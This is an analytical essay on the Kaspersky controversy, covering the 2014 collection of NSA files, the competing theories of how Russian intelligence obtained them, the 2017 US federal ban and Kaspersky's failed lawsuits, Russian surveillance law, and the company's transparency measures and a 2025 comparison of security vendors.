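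In *Russia Has Turned Kaspersky Software Into Tool for Spying*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 11 October, Harris and Lubold (2017) cited unnamed current and former officials who said that Russia had modified the program to look for classified documents, and that this could only have happened with the company's knowledge. A former official, also unnamed, called Kaspersky a "witting partner". According to a passage that a reader copied into the comments on Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017), US agencies had also run experiments in which they tried to trick Kaspersky's software into registering classified material on a computer they were watching, and the results persuaded officials that someone was using the software to find secrets.

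Named sources mostly spoke about what was possible. Blake Darché, a former NSA operator, called antivirus software "the ultimate backdoor". Steven Hall, who used to run the CIA's Russian operations, said that Eugene Kaspersky was at Putin's mercy. Neither claimed to have seen evidence of the theft. In *Yet Another Russian Hack of the NSA*, Schneier (2017) observed that the first Journal article contained "no evidence, only unnamed sources", though he still thought the story was a huge deal.

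The unnamed sources got some things right. One told the Post that the employee had meant no harm and had taken the tools home to finish his work. Schneier didn't believe it, but Pho said much the same in court a year later, and prosecutors charged him only with keeping the material. This is a reason to trust the sources on what happened at the NSA, but less of a reason to trust them on what happened inside Kaspersky, which they knew about largely through Israel.

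### What Kaspersky found in its records

Kaspersky first said that it had no knowledge of the situation. Then, on 25 October, it announced that in 2014 its software had collected the source code of a suspected NSA tool from an American computer, and that Eugene Kaspersky had asked for the code to be deleted. This fits poorly with its first answer, although the company may not have made the connection at once because the newspapers had dated the theft to 2015. It told Reuters that it assumed the two episodes were the same (*Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code*, 2017).

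The fullest account is Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. The company assigned the investigation to analysts of non-Russian origin who worked outside Russia. They guessed that the stolen files were related to Equation Group, whose tools Kaspersky had been hunting since March 2014, and searched the company's records for alerts from the relevant signatures. Some of the signatures were silent tests that also matched harmless files, and one had fired almost 1.5 million times in September 2014 alone. The analysts therefore started with the signatures that had fired least and worked down the list. This led them to a computer where one signature had fired many times in quick succession. Kaspersky's software had detected 37 different files on it, and the file paths suggested that a developer of Equation tools had plugged in removable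 drives.

Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* (2017) gives the order of events. The company's antivirus software first detected Equation malware on the computer on 11 September 2014. On 4 October the user ran a fake activation tool for a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which installed a backdoor. He must have switched off the antivirus software to do this, because it already recognised the tool. When he later switched it back on, it blocked the backdoor. He then scanned the computer several times, and the software found new variants of Equation malware, some in a compressed archive. He had left KSN and automatic sample submission on, so the software uploaded the whole archive to Kaspersky.

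An analyst opened the archive and found malware, source code and four Word documents with classification markings. The October announcement had not mentioned the documents. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, and the company deleted the archive at his request. It kept the individual malicious programs that its signatures had detected. The company said that no signature had matched the documents and that it had collected them only because they were in the same archive. It later ordered its analysts to delete any classified material they received by accident.

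Kaspersky's account is fairly believable, partly because it contains an embarrassing admission: the company's software had taken secret American documents from a private computer, which is what its critics had warned about. But the evidence comes from Kaspersky's own records. The company withheld the file names and paths to protect the user's privacy, and it deleted the archive. The deletion is weak evidence either way, because a company nervous about holding state secrets would have deleted the archive, but so would one that had already passed on a copy.

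Kaspersky emphasized the backdoor, known as Mokes or Smoke Loader. It said a Russian hacker had allegedly created the program in 2011 and offered it for sale on underground forums. In autumn 2014 the program's control servers were registered to someone with a Chinese name and address, which may have been false. The company also listed 121 other kinds of alert from the computer and thought the user might have "leaked information to many hands". The computer may not have been as badly infected as that number suggests. Many of the alerts were for adware, old exploits and password-stealing tools, and a man who wrote hacking tools for a living might have kept some of them on purpose.

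The company also described what look like American attempts to test its software. After it published its Equation Group research in February 2015, several more computers running its products appeared in the same range of internet addresses, each containing Equation samples. Kaspersky took them for decoys and said it had received no unusual non-executable files from them. If these were the computers in the US experiments, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same test. Neither side has published the data.

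In response to the alleged keyword searches, Kaspersky said it had checked its signature databases and found no signatures based on classification markings. It did find a 2015 signature containing the words "secret" and "pass" and the Georgian word for "secret". An analyst had written it to detect TeamSpy, malware that steals files with such words in their names. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen might have misunderstood the signature. This is possible, but it explains only part of the allegation, because the Times wrote about code names of US programmes. The signatures for Equation Group are a better explanation, because that malware was full of NSA code names such as STRAITACID and DRINKPARSLEY.

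### Dates that don't match

The Journal dated the theft to 2015 and its discovery to spring 2016. The Post reported that the Israelis found the tools in 2015, and the Times said they had detected the Russian operation "more than two years ago", which means before October 2015. Kaspersky said the incident took place between 11 September and 17 November 2014, and that it received no detections from that user in 2015. The company thought the leakers or reporters had mixed up their dates.

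Kaspersky's dates are compatible with Israel's. The Intercept put the break-in before 18 November 2014, when Microsoft fixed a flaw the attackers had used. The attackers had built one of their exploits that July and August, and they could well have been inside Kaspersky's systems when the archive arrived. Even if they came later, they could still have found the malicious programs Kaspersky had kept, which would have looked like NSA tools.

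Pho's plea agreement suggests the NSA found out before spring 2016, the date the Journal gave. He stopped taking material home in March 2015, and The Intercept thought Israel had warned the NSA in late 2014 or early 2015. If the agency caught him then, the Journal's date is either wrong or refers to a later stage of the inquiry.

Another possibility is that someone in Russia learned from the 2014 upload that the computer was interesting and sent hackers after it in 2015. This would fit the Journal's first story, in which the hackers used Kaspersky's software to find their target. Kaspersky's records wouldn't necessarily show the later hack.

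### How the files could have reached Russian intelligence

The published facts leave five main explanations, some of which could be true together.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Published facts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Willing help | Staff knowingly search for secrets or hand over files | Unnamed officials said the searches required the company's knowledge |
| Compelled help | The same searches or handovers, after an order the company may have to keep secret | Russian law allows the FSB to give such orders |
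| Russian break-in, or a spy on the staff | Managers know nothing, and files leak from Kaspersky's servers | Israeli hackers went unnoticed there for months |
| Interception in transit | Russia can copy what customers' computers upload, but doesn't choose what they search for | The uploads crossed Russian networks |
| Theft through other malware | Files leave the computer without passing through Kaspersky | Kaspersky recorded a backdoor on the computer |

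If the Times story is right that Israel saw Russian government hackers running searches through Kaspersky's software, then interception and the backdoor can't be the whole explanation, because neither would give the hackers control of the scanner. If Israel only found NSA tools on the network, all five explanations remain possible.

Dave Aitel, the former NSA analyst, believed that someone inside Kaspersky had searched for specific code names on behalf of the FSB, and thought it "ridiculous" that the company could have come across them by chance. This argument is weak, because the names were in the malware that the company had been studying for months. Aitel also cited a report that Kaspersky's American sales staff had boasted in 2015 that the software could help catch terrorists, and reasoned that the company might have made the same offer to Moscow. Kaspersky denied the report. This argument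 is better, but Aitel was still guessing about an offer to Moscow.

The officials' claim that the company must have known is also weaker than it sounds, because such a search needs only a new signature. Kaspersky says one group of staff writes signatures, another must approve them, and none of its Equation researchers could release one alone. If so, a lone spy would have struggled to get an obvious search for state secrets past a colleague, but a signature built from NSA code names would have looked like ordinary malware research.

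Outsiders could hardly tell compelled help from willing help. The same Post story disclosed that the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had concluded in a classified report that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. This conclusion is more specific than most of the claims against the company, but it does not explain how the FSB would have gained access.

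The Intercept suggested that Russia could have obtained the files without Kaspersky's cooperation. In this account, Kaspersky found the code names in malware and wrote silent signatures to collect more samples, which Russian hackers inside its servers then stole. Intelligence agencies call this fourth-party collection, and an NSA document leaked by Snowden describes the practice. Five days after The Intercept published its theory, Kaspersky admitted to collecting the archive, which fits the theory well. Kaspersky detected no Russian intruders, but it had taken months to notice even the Israelis. AFP's *Kaspersky in focus as US-Russia cyber-tensions rise* (2017) quotes two experts who also doubted that the company had helped willingly. Weimann thought that the Russian government had probably "piggybacked" on Kaspersky, and Lewis called the company "an unwilling tool".

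Interception was possible because Kaspersky's data passed through Russian internet providers, which are subject to a state surveillance system called SORM. A spokeswoman said the company encrypted the data and did not decrypt it for the government. The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov was very sceptical. He said Kaspersky needed an FSB licence to handle encrypted information, which made it "completely transparent" to the agency.

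Vesselin Bontchev, a veteran antivirus researcher, suggested another way around the encryption in a comment under Schneier's first post. Google's security researchers had found that Kaspersky's software did not properly check the certificates that prove a server's identity. An interceptor could exploit such a flaw by posing as the intended server, and the software would then encrypt the data for the interceptor. Bontchev guessed that the uploads had the same weakness. If so, Russian spies could have seen reports of new Equation malware on Pho's computer and then hacked the computer themselves. Bontchev, who knew Eugene Kaspersky personally and vouched for his integrity, labelled this theory as speculation.

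Theft through the backdoor would clear Kaspersky completely, so the company had an interest in promoting that explanation, but it hasn't shown that anyone took files that way. A criminal running common malware would also have had to realise that this victim worked for the NSA, then sell or give the files to Russian intelligence. That is possible, but it would make the Israeli discovery a coincidence in either version.

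On the public evidence, Kaspersky's account of how it got the archive is more convincing than the claim that it went looking for American secrets. The only public evidence about what happened to the files afterwards is Kaspersky's denial and the conflicting claims of officials, most of whom spoke anonymously. If those officials are right that Russia got the files through Kaspersky, a break-in, a spy on the staff or an order from the FSB each seems at least as likely as willing help from the company's management.

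### The tip about Harold Martin

In 2016 Kaspersky's staff helped the NSA catch someone else who had taken its secrets home. Politico reported this in January 2019, citing two anonymous sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kaspersky employees helped the NSA catch a data-stealing contractor* (2019). An anonymous Twitter account had sent five private messages to two Kaspersky researchers. Half an hour later, according to Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019), a group called the Shadow Brokers offered stolen NSA hacking tools for auction. Tom's Guide's *Kaspersky Helped NSA Catch Spyware Leaker (Report)* reports that Kaspersky's researchers gave the NSA screenshots of the messages, along with the name and location of the man they thought had sent them.

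He was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. The FBI used the messages to get search warrants, as Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Was a Suspect In Shadow Brokers Leak* explains, and arrested him in August 2016. He later admitted keeping classified material, some of it stolen up to two decades earlier, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*.

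A court ruling quoted in emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018) supports part of the story. The judge wrote that Martin had asked for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks", hours before the auction notice. The recipient's name is blacked out, so Politico's two sources are still the only evidence for Kaspersky's role. Those sources are unnamed and warrant the same caution as the unnamed officials who accuse the company.

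If the story is true, it is good evidence that at least some of Kaspersky's staff were willing to help American intelligence. An NSA contractor with access to the agency's hacking tools was asking for a meeting, and a company loyal to Russian intelligence would have been tempted to pass him to Moscow instead of reporting him. But the researchers also had a selfish reason to report him, because the messages could have been an American trap. The tip came almost two years after Kaspersky received the archive from Maryland, so it doesn't show whether Russian spies were already in the company's servers or whether the FSB had ordered someone there to hand over a copy.

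## The 2017 ban on US government use and the court challenge

By the time newspapers reported the theft of the NSA files in October 2017, the US government had already ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. It published six reasons for the order, none of them an accusation that the company had stolen anything. Officials argued that the software was a risk whether or not Kaspersky had done wrong. In 2018, two courts rejected the company's attempts to overturn the ban.

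### From a Senate question to a federal law

In March 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked a panel of security experts whether they would feel comfortable using Kaspersky's products. One said no and advised Rubio not to use them either, while another said Kaspersky was "not an arm of the Russian government". *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the exchange in its detailed history of the ban. In May Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, whether they would install the software on their own computers. All six said no, Judge Tatel (2018) wrote in the appeals court's ruling, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Their answers influenced Congress but included no evidence that outsiders could check.

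On 11 July the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The removal did not affect copies that agencies had already installed.

Also in July, Bloomberg reported on internal Kaspersky emails about the company's dealings with the FSB. Kaspersky denies having helped the FSB with cyber-espionage, according to The Moscow Times (2018). The denial covers only espionage, and the company had long acknowledged working with the FSB on criminal cases. Emails about work for the FSB would therefore be evidence of misconduct only if they showed the company spying or handing over customers' files.

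On 18 July Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security and offered to answer questions. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) thanked him in August and said it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from the department on 13 September, when Acting Secretary Elaine Duke issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01.

Such a directive is a compulsory order to federal agencies about the security of their computers. The statute authorizing it, quoted in a Federal Register notice (2017), requires only a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. Agencies had 30 days to look for Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days, until 12 December, to start carrying it out. Fourteen agencies found Kaspersky products on their systems.

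According to the text published by CISA, the directive did not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because DHS has no authority to issue such directives for them. It also exempted two Kaspersky services, Threat Intelligence and Security Training, and any Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Exempting the services makes some sense, since an agency can read a report about hackers without giving its author access to a computer. Exempting embedded code is harder to justify on security grounds, because an embedded Kaspersky scanner may have as much access to a computer as Kaspersky's own products.

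Congress closed these gaps. The Senate Armed Services Committee first proposed a ban for the Defense Department only, but Senator Jeanne Shaheen introduced an amendment to extend it to every agency. A version of her text became section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The section also covers the company's successors, the companies it controls and any company that controls it. It has no exemption for the military or the spy agencies and no expiry date.

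### The evidence the government published

Duke gave six main reasons for the directive:

- Federal agencies were using Kaspersky's products, and the company intended to sell them more.
- Antivirus software has broad access to files and high privileges, which an attacker could exploit.
- The products automatically sent data to servers in Russia or accessible from there.
- Russia had hacked US government systems and would probably do so again.
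- Kaspersky and its officials had ties to the Russian government, and specifically to its intelligence services.
- Russian law let the intelligence services request or compel the company's help, and intercept communications on Russian networks.

The list covers capability, relationships and legal compulsion, but includes no evidence of actual misconduct. Duke acknowledged this, writing that the risks existed "regardless of whether" anyone had already used the products for malicious purposes. She said classified information she had seen further supported the ban, but she considered the unclassified evidence sufficient.

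Jeanette Manfra, the DHS assistant secretary for cybersecurity, set out that evidence in a memo. She warned of malicious updates and stolen files, and also that a hostile vendor could program the scanner to ignore particular malicious files, which would let Russian hackers in undetected without Kaspersky collecting anything. She pointed out that the company needed licences and certificates from the FSB, which could make them conditional on cooperation. This is more relevant than Eugene Kaspersky's education, which she also cited, because it gives the FSB current leverage over the company.

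Kaspersky's *Complaint* (2017) objected that most of the evidence was uncorroborated press and television reports, some with anonymous sources. It listed Bloomberg, Wired, Forbes, Fox News and the Rachel Maddow Show. It also quoted a heading from a later DHS memo, "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing". By Kaspersky's account, Manfra told a House committee in November that the government had no conclusive evidence that the company had facilitated a breach of a federal system. Asked about other media reports, she said she couldn't make a judgment based on press coverage, although her own memo had relied on many press reports. The company was right that the cited evidence of wrongdoing was thin. But Manfra's statement did not rule out inconclusive evidence, and she could not have discussed classified material at a public hearing.

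The US intelligence agencies reached a similar view in the 2017 ODNI memo, which the government later released with redactions. According to the transcription on Schneier's blog, they assessed that Kaspersky's software risked exposing government and commercial networks to Russian intelligence, even though it consistently ranked among the best antivirus products in the world. Like DHS, they cited the software's access and Russian law. They also repeated the 2015 accusation that Kaspersky had sabotaged rival products, attributing it to "international media". The legible text does not allege that Kaspersky spied on anyone, but the redactions reportedly cover about half of the two pages, so this is only weak evidence that the agencies had no such allegation.

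### What Russian law requires

DHS asked Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, to report on the relevant Russian law. He delivered his report on 2 December 2017, and Duke confirmed the directive four days later. Kaspersky complained that it had no chance to answer the new material. It eventually commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala University in Sweden who had practised and taught Russian law for decades. He finished the reply, *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober*, in January 2019, after the courts had ruled. The title of CyberScoop's *Kaspersky Lab appeals to court of public opinion with ‘unbiased’ assessment* suggests that Kaspersky was by then addressing the public.

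The two professors discussed three statutes. The law on the FSB sets out the agency's powers and companies' duties towards it. Article 10.1 of the law on information covers "organisers of dissemination of information on the Internet", a category that includes messaging services. The law on operational-investigative activity regulates how the FSB may investigate, including by intercepting communications and obtaining data from computers. According to the Global Network Initiative (2015), interception normally requires a court order unless, for example, the person concerned consents.

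| Question | DHS and Maggs | Hober |
|---|---|---|
| Must Kaspersky assist the FSB if asked? | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the law |
| Can the FSB place its officers in the company? | Yes, with the company's consent | Yes, if the head of the company agrees |
| Must Kaspersky store data in Russia and give it to the FSB? | Yes: metadata already, and content from July 2018 | No, because it does not disseminate information as the law defines it |
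| Must it install equipment that lets the FSB monitor its traffic with customers? | Yes | No, because it is not a communications provider |

The agreement in the first row matters most. Hober wrote that under Article 15 of the law on the FSB, private companies "have an obligation to assist" the agency if it asks. Kaspersky misstated its own expert's conclusion when it summarised his findings on its website, saying that the FSB may ask for cooperation "but the company is not obliged" to give it. The confusion may come from Hober's argument that Article 13, which gives the FSB a right to receive information, does not oblige anyone to provide it. That reading is strained, because a right to receive information means little if nobody has to provide it, and Article 15 would still apply.

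Hober pointed out that the FSB's requests must fall within its legal powers, and that a company can complain to prosecutors or the courts. The messaging service Telegram tried this. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Moscow court found Telegram guilty in October 2017 of refusing to give the FSB information required under Article 10.1, and Russia's Supreme Court sided with the FSB in March 2018. The case gives little confidence that other appeals would succeed, though it doesn't prove that all of them would fail.

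Hober's argument is stronger on the duties to store data and install equipment. Article 10.1 fits Telegram much better than Kaspersky, because Telegram carries messages between its users and Kaspersky doesn't. Even ODNI wrote in its critical 2023 paper that the duty to provide equipment applies to entities with "telecommunications-related services", while the duty to assist applies to all companies in Russia. But Hober also claimed that Kaspersky does not operate computer programs intended for internet users, which is odd because the company sells antivirus software with a cloud service.

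Even if Hober is right about Kaspersky, the FSB can intercept the company's data at Russian internet providers. Maggs noted that Kaspersky did not deny using Russian networks to exchange data with customers. The Internet Governance Project (2018) suggested that a technical analysis of how data from US agencies travelled through those networks could have clarified the risk. Such an analysis would have been a better use of effort than arguing over who counts as an "organiser of dissemination".

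The FSB may not need a statute to make a company cooperate. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, concluded that the Russian state cannot control every company and hacker all the time, but can coerce any one of them at a given moment. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *U.S. Policy Toolkit for Kaspersky Labs* goes further, describing the agencies' power over internet businesses as "virtually unfettered", in practice as well as in law. If either view is correct, a legal opinion about Kaspersky's exact duties would offer its customers little reassurance.

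### Two lawsuits

Kaspersky sued DHS on 18 December 2017. It argued that the department had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by condemning the company's products without notice or a hearing. It also argued that press reports were not the "substantial evidence" required by the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

DHS gave the company a chance to respond, but only after issuing the directive. Kaspersky submitted a long reply on 10 November and met DHS officials on 29 November. Manfra's staff answered the company's arguments in about 18 pages, and Duke then kept the directive unchanged. Some agencies had already removed the software by then. The company called the process "illusory". That seems a little strong, given the detailed answers, but DHS never explained publicly why it couldn't have questioned Kaspersky in August, when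 the company was offering to answer questions.

Neither court decided whether the process was fair, because Kaspersky lacked standing to challenge the directive. Standing requires, among other things, that winning the case would probably relieve the plaintiff's harm. Congress had banned the same products in section 1634, so cancelling the directive would have won Kaspersky no federal customers. The company argued that it would at least regain the right to sell until the law took effect in October 2018. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this right "worthless", because no agency would buy and install software that it had to remove within months.

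After the government raised this problem in court, Kaspersky filed a second suit in February 2018, this time against section 1634. It argued that the section was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In that complaint, Kaspersky (2018) stressed that no court had ever convicted it of a crime or made any finding against it. The district court dismissed both suits on 30 May 2018, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissals on 30 November.

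The government accepted that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky. The parties disputed whether the ban amounted to punishment, and the courts applied three tests to decide.

The most important test is the functional one, under which a court decides whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment. The judge identifies the purpose, measures the burden and checks whether the burden is so excessive that the stated purpose looks like a pretext. Here the purpose was to protect federal computers, and the direct burden was small because federal licences for Kaspersky's products were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its annual US sales.

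Kaspersky argued that Congress could have taken a milder approach by setting an expiry date, exempting services, allowing the products if the company stopped operating in Russia, or relying on debarment, the usual procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel replied that debarment stops only future contracts and would have left the installed software in place. He thought the other options would either protect federal systems less well or do little to ease the burden on the company.

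Kaspersky also asked why Congress hadn't written a general rule for every security vendor with servers or business in Russia. Tatel answered that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky but not the others, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. He added that section 1634 ordered a wider review of how the government removes suspect products.

The historical test compares a law with punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession. Kaspersky cited laws that barred former Confederate sympathisers from working as priests or lawyers, and communists from holding office in trade unions. The courts rejected the comparison because the company could still sell to customers other than the US government. Tatel also wrote that being branded disloyal hurts people in a way that it cannot hurt a corporation, for which reputation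 is a financial asset.

Under the motivational test, the courts looked for signs that Congress had wanted to punish Kaspersky. The company could offer only a few public remarks by Shaheen, who had called the case against it "overwhelming", and both courts read them as concern about security. More persuasively, the district court added that Congress had banned the use of the products and not just their purchase, which forced agencies to spend time and money finding and removing them. Congress could have hurt Kaspersky at less expense if that had been its only aim.

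### How much proof the courts required

The courts considered whether Congress could reasonably act on a risk and did not decide whether Kaspersky had spied. Because the government had moved to dismiss the challenge to section 1634 before any trial, the judges had to accept the facts in Kaspersky's complaint as true. Tatel used the congressional hearings only as a record of what Congress had heard, "not for its truth, but for its existence". Kaspersky would therefore have lost even if it were innocent, so the rulings do not prove that it spied.

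In the appeals ruling, Tatel wrote that section 1634 would pass even if the government's non-punitive aims had to be "clear and convincing". The phrase here describes the purpose of the law, not the strength of the evidence against Kaspersky. It could mislead readers because lawyers also use it for a high standard of proof.

The best argument for this standard is that the government was choosing what to run on its own computers. Wrongly dropping an honest vendor would lose the government a good product with plenty of substitutes and the vendor a tiny part of its sales, whereas wrongly keeping a compromised one could let Russia read or sabotage federal systems. The second mistake would do so much more harm that even a fairly small probability of compromise justifies removal. Waiting for proof would be an especially poor policy for antivirus software, because a search aimed at a few customers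 is so hard to detect. Tatel wrote that Congress need not wait for threats to cause "empirically provable consequences". Even proof of the company's honesty would not have settled the matter. Sean Kanuck, the former CIA officer, told Congress that Russia could use its surveillance laws to exploit Kaspersky's access without the company's willing complicity.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it has no obvious limit. The Internet Governance Project warned that DHS's argument about privileged access could apply to any antivirus product, and that other countries could use the same standard to ban American software. American vendors also answer to a government that hacks foreign networks and can compel companies to help. Tatel replied that Kaspersky was "in a class of its own", given its ties and Russia's record of attacks on the United States. The distinction is reasonable from Washington's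 point of view, but Beijing or Moscow could make a similar case against an American company. The standard also gives an honest vendor almost no way to clear itself, because even if it rebuts an accusation of spying, it is still in Russia, and the courts did not require Congress to provide a way to lift the ban if it left.

The ban also cost Kaspersky far more than its federal sales. Tatel described the law as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", but most customers don't have this much influence on other buyers. Christopher Krebs, a senior DHS official, said in October 2017 that the directive sent "a fairly strong signal" to consumers. By then several retailers had stopped selling the products, and Kaspersky reported a sharp fall in retail sales and an unprecedented number of returns. Robert Hannigan, a former head of Britain's GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that any sensible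 company outside the United States would be looking at the directive too, even though he considered the antivirus product fairly good.

For the government's own computers, the argument from unequal losses still seems stronger. Kaspersky's wider losses were real, but it would be strange to make an agency keep software it distrusts because other customers might also drop it. The argument is weaker when a government decides for private buyers who know the risk and are willing to accept it, as the United States did when it banned sales of the software in 2024.

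## Source-code reviews and the split among other governments, from 2017

In July 2017 Kaspersky offered to let the US government examine its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. In October, a month after the federal ban, it launched a much broader campaign to win back trust, the Global Transparency Initiative. Fortune (2017) reported that the company promised independent reviews of its code and internal processes and "transparency centers" in the United States, Europe and Asia. Kaspersky later added data centres in Switzerland, outside audits, larger rewards for people who find flaws, and regular reports on government requests for data.

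The company now lists 13 transparency centres, including ones in Zurich, Madrid, Kigali and Bogota. None is in the United States. The list also does not include a centre in New Brunswick, Canada, that the company had planned to open in early 2021.

### What a code review can find

According to Kaspersky, visitors to a centre can read the source code, software updates and threat detection rules. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky advances Global Transparency Initiative* explains that they can also compile the code into a working program and compare the result with the modules the company has released. Without this comparison, a dishonest vendor could show visitors clean code and ship something else. The comparison could also reveal that an intruder had tampered with the finished program without the company's knowledge. Visitors would need to bring a copy from their own computers, though, since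 a match with a copy supplied by Kaspersky would prove little.

Reading the source code might uncover a backdoor that staff had written willingly or under orders. A deliberate vulnerability would be harder to spot, because a well-made one looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Kaspersky's engineers could design vulnerabilities into the code.

The source code also doesn't include the signatures, which arrive separately and can change daily. Visitors can inspect the detection rules, but a rule sent to three customers for one afternoon could be gone before anyone looked. A review therefore has a reasonable chance of catching a permanent spying feature but would almost certainly miss a brief search aimed at a few customers.

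A reviewer also cannot tell from the code what happens to a file after it reaches the company. SecurityWeek's *UK Warns Against Gov Use of Russia-based AV Companies* made this point about the NSA files from Maryland, since no code review could establish how Russian intelligence learned of them. British engineers were already examining the code of the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in Banbury, but this was an imperfect model for Kaspersky. Huawei made network hardware, and its firmware is easier to analyse than the traffic flowing in and out of an antivirus company's cloud.

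### Moving the data to Zurich

Kaspersky began processing European users' data in Zurich in 2018. By November 2020 it had done the same for users in the United States, Canada and a number of Asia-Pacific countries, and Latin America and the Middle East followed. The data includes suspicious files and previously unknown malware that customers' computers send to KSN, according to Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative status update*. The title of Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* overstates the change, since Kaspersky says it moved "part" of its data-processing infrastructure.

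The move helps most against interception, because a file sent from Munich to Zurich doesn't have to cross Russian networks. The FSB also can't simply seize servers in Switzerland.

Swiss servers do much less to prevent compelled help. If an engineer in Moscow can log in to a server in Zurich, the FSB can order that engineer to copy a file from it. A willing helper could also copy it, as could a hacker with the engineer's password. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later rejected further safeguards that Kaspersky offered, partly because employees in Russia would have kept this kind of remote access.

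Kaspersky told Fortune (2018) that an independent organisation would supervise the Swiss storage and that every access to the data would be logged for review. If good logs had existed in 2014, investigators could have checked who opened the Maryland archive and whether anyone copied it, instead of relying on the company's word. But opening suspicious documents is an analyst's job, so a spy's log entries might look like any other analyst's. The logs would also be of little use unless the supervisors were independent of the company and read them.

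Kaspersky sells a private version of KSN that runs on the customer's own premises and sends no data out, according to its *Global Cybersecurity & Digital Privacy Solutions*. If it works as described, it protects documents far better than moving the company's servers does. But the customer still has to accept updates, and a malicious update could do damage without sending any data back.

### Audits, bounties and request reports

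An outside SOC 2 audit covers the controls on how Kaspersky develops its antivirus databases, including the detection rules. These controls can hinder a lone spy on the staff or an intruder with a stolen password. They are much weaker if managers cooperate with the state because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out, the company's leaders can change internal policies at will. An auditor can also confirm that a colleague approved a detection rule, but may not know the rule's real purpose.

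Kaspersky pays up to $100,000 for reports of severe vulnerabilities in its products. These bounties can close holes that an outside attacker might use, such as the certificate flaw Google's researchers found, but they don't protect against an employee with legitimate access.

The company has also published a report every six months since October 2021 on requests from governments and law enforcement. The reports show only the formal requests the company acknowledges, so they wouldn't include a secret order or private pressure on an employee.

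None of these measures addresses two of the American concerns. Kaspersky could hold back new signatures from chosen customers, or tell Russian hackers which customers run software with a known flaw. Neither would require changing the code. A customer might detect the first by comparing its signatures with other customers', but the second would leave no trace on the customer's computers. Overall, the initiative protects customers more from intruders than from the FSB, which was the main reason for the bans.

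### The 2025 comparison of vendors

Austrian businesses kept asking their chamber of commerce whether they could trust security software, and some mentioned Germany's 2022 warning about Kaspersky. In response, the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (TRACS, 2025) compared 14 business products. It was published on 5 December 2025, according to AMTSO's *AV-Comparatives* (2025).

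The chamber commissioned the study from MCI, a university of applied sciences in Innsbruck. AV-Comparatives ran the technical tests, helped write the report and published it. The laboratory receives public subsidies, but vendors can pay it for advice and for the right to use its logos, according to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*. One of its founders is also the spokesman of an IT security group within the chamber. These links give no obvious reason to favour Kaspersky over the other 13 vendors.

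The researchers first used a standard questionnaire to review licence agreements, privacy policies and vendors' websites, and an outside law firm checked the legal findings. The testers then installed each product with typical settings and recorded its network traffic, decrypting it where they could. They browsed websites, downloaded files, opened clean and malicious ones, and left the machine idle for 24 hours.

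Kaspersky did well on openness. Kaspersky, Cisco and Microsoft were the only vendors to advertise transparency centres and the only ones to publish regular reports on government requests. All 14 vendors had passed a SOC 2 audit and nine ran open bounty programmes, so these measures did less to set Kaspersky apart. Most of the other vendors stated whether they encrypt the data they store, but Kaspersky didn't.

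In the traffic tests, every product sent its maker the name and full path of a malicious file. The testers saw the Bitdefender, Check Point and WithSecure products upload the file itself, but did not see Kaspersky's do so. Check Point's product also uploaded a harmless Excel sheet that the testers had downloaded. The testers saw every product except Kaspersky's send the computer's MAC address, a hardware identifier for its network connection.

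This is mildly reassuring about Kaspersky's everyday behaviour. But the testers could not decrypt all the traffic or follow the data beyond the vendor's servers, and they warned that a product might send data they had not observed. AV-Comparatives' 2023 study had already established that Kaspersky's consumer products can upload suspicious documents, so the absence of an upload in one test doesn't mean that the company can't collect them. The researchers reported no deviations in Kaspersky's practices compared with other vendors, but they tested normal use, which a spy agency interested in only a few customers would not change.

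The researchers refused to rank the vendors because contracts vary by region, practices change and customers have different priorities. Kaspersky nevertheless described itself in a January 2026 press release as one of the most transparent vendors in the study (Kaspersky, 2026), and it says on its transparency website that the study ranked it highest. Kaspersky's *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”* states that the study contains no ranking and explains the company's own scoring. Kaspersky divided the findings into 60 categories and put itself above the industry norm in 18 and in line with it in 39. It gave itself credit for six common types of data that the testers had not seen it send, although they had warned against inferring that unobserved data was not sent.

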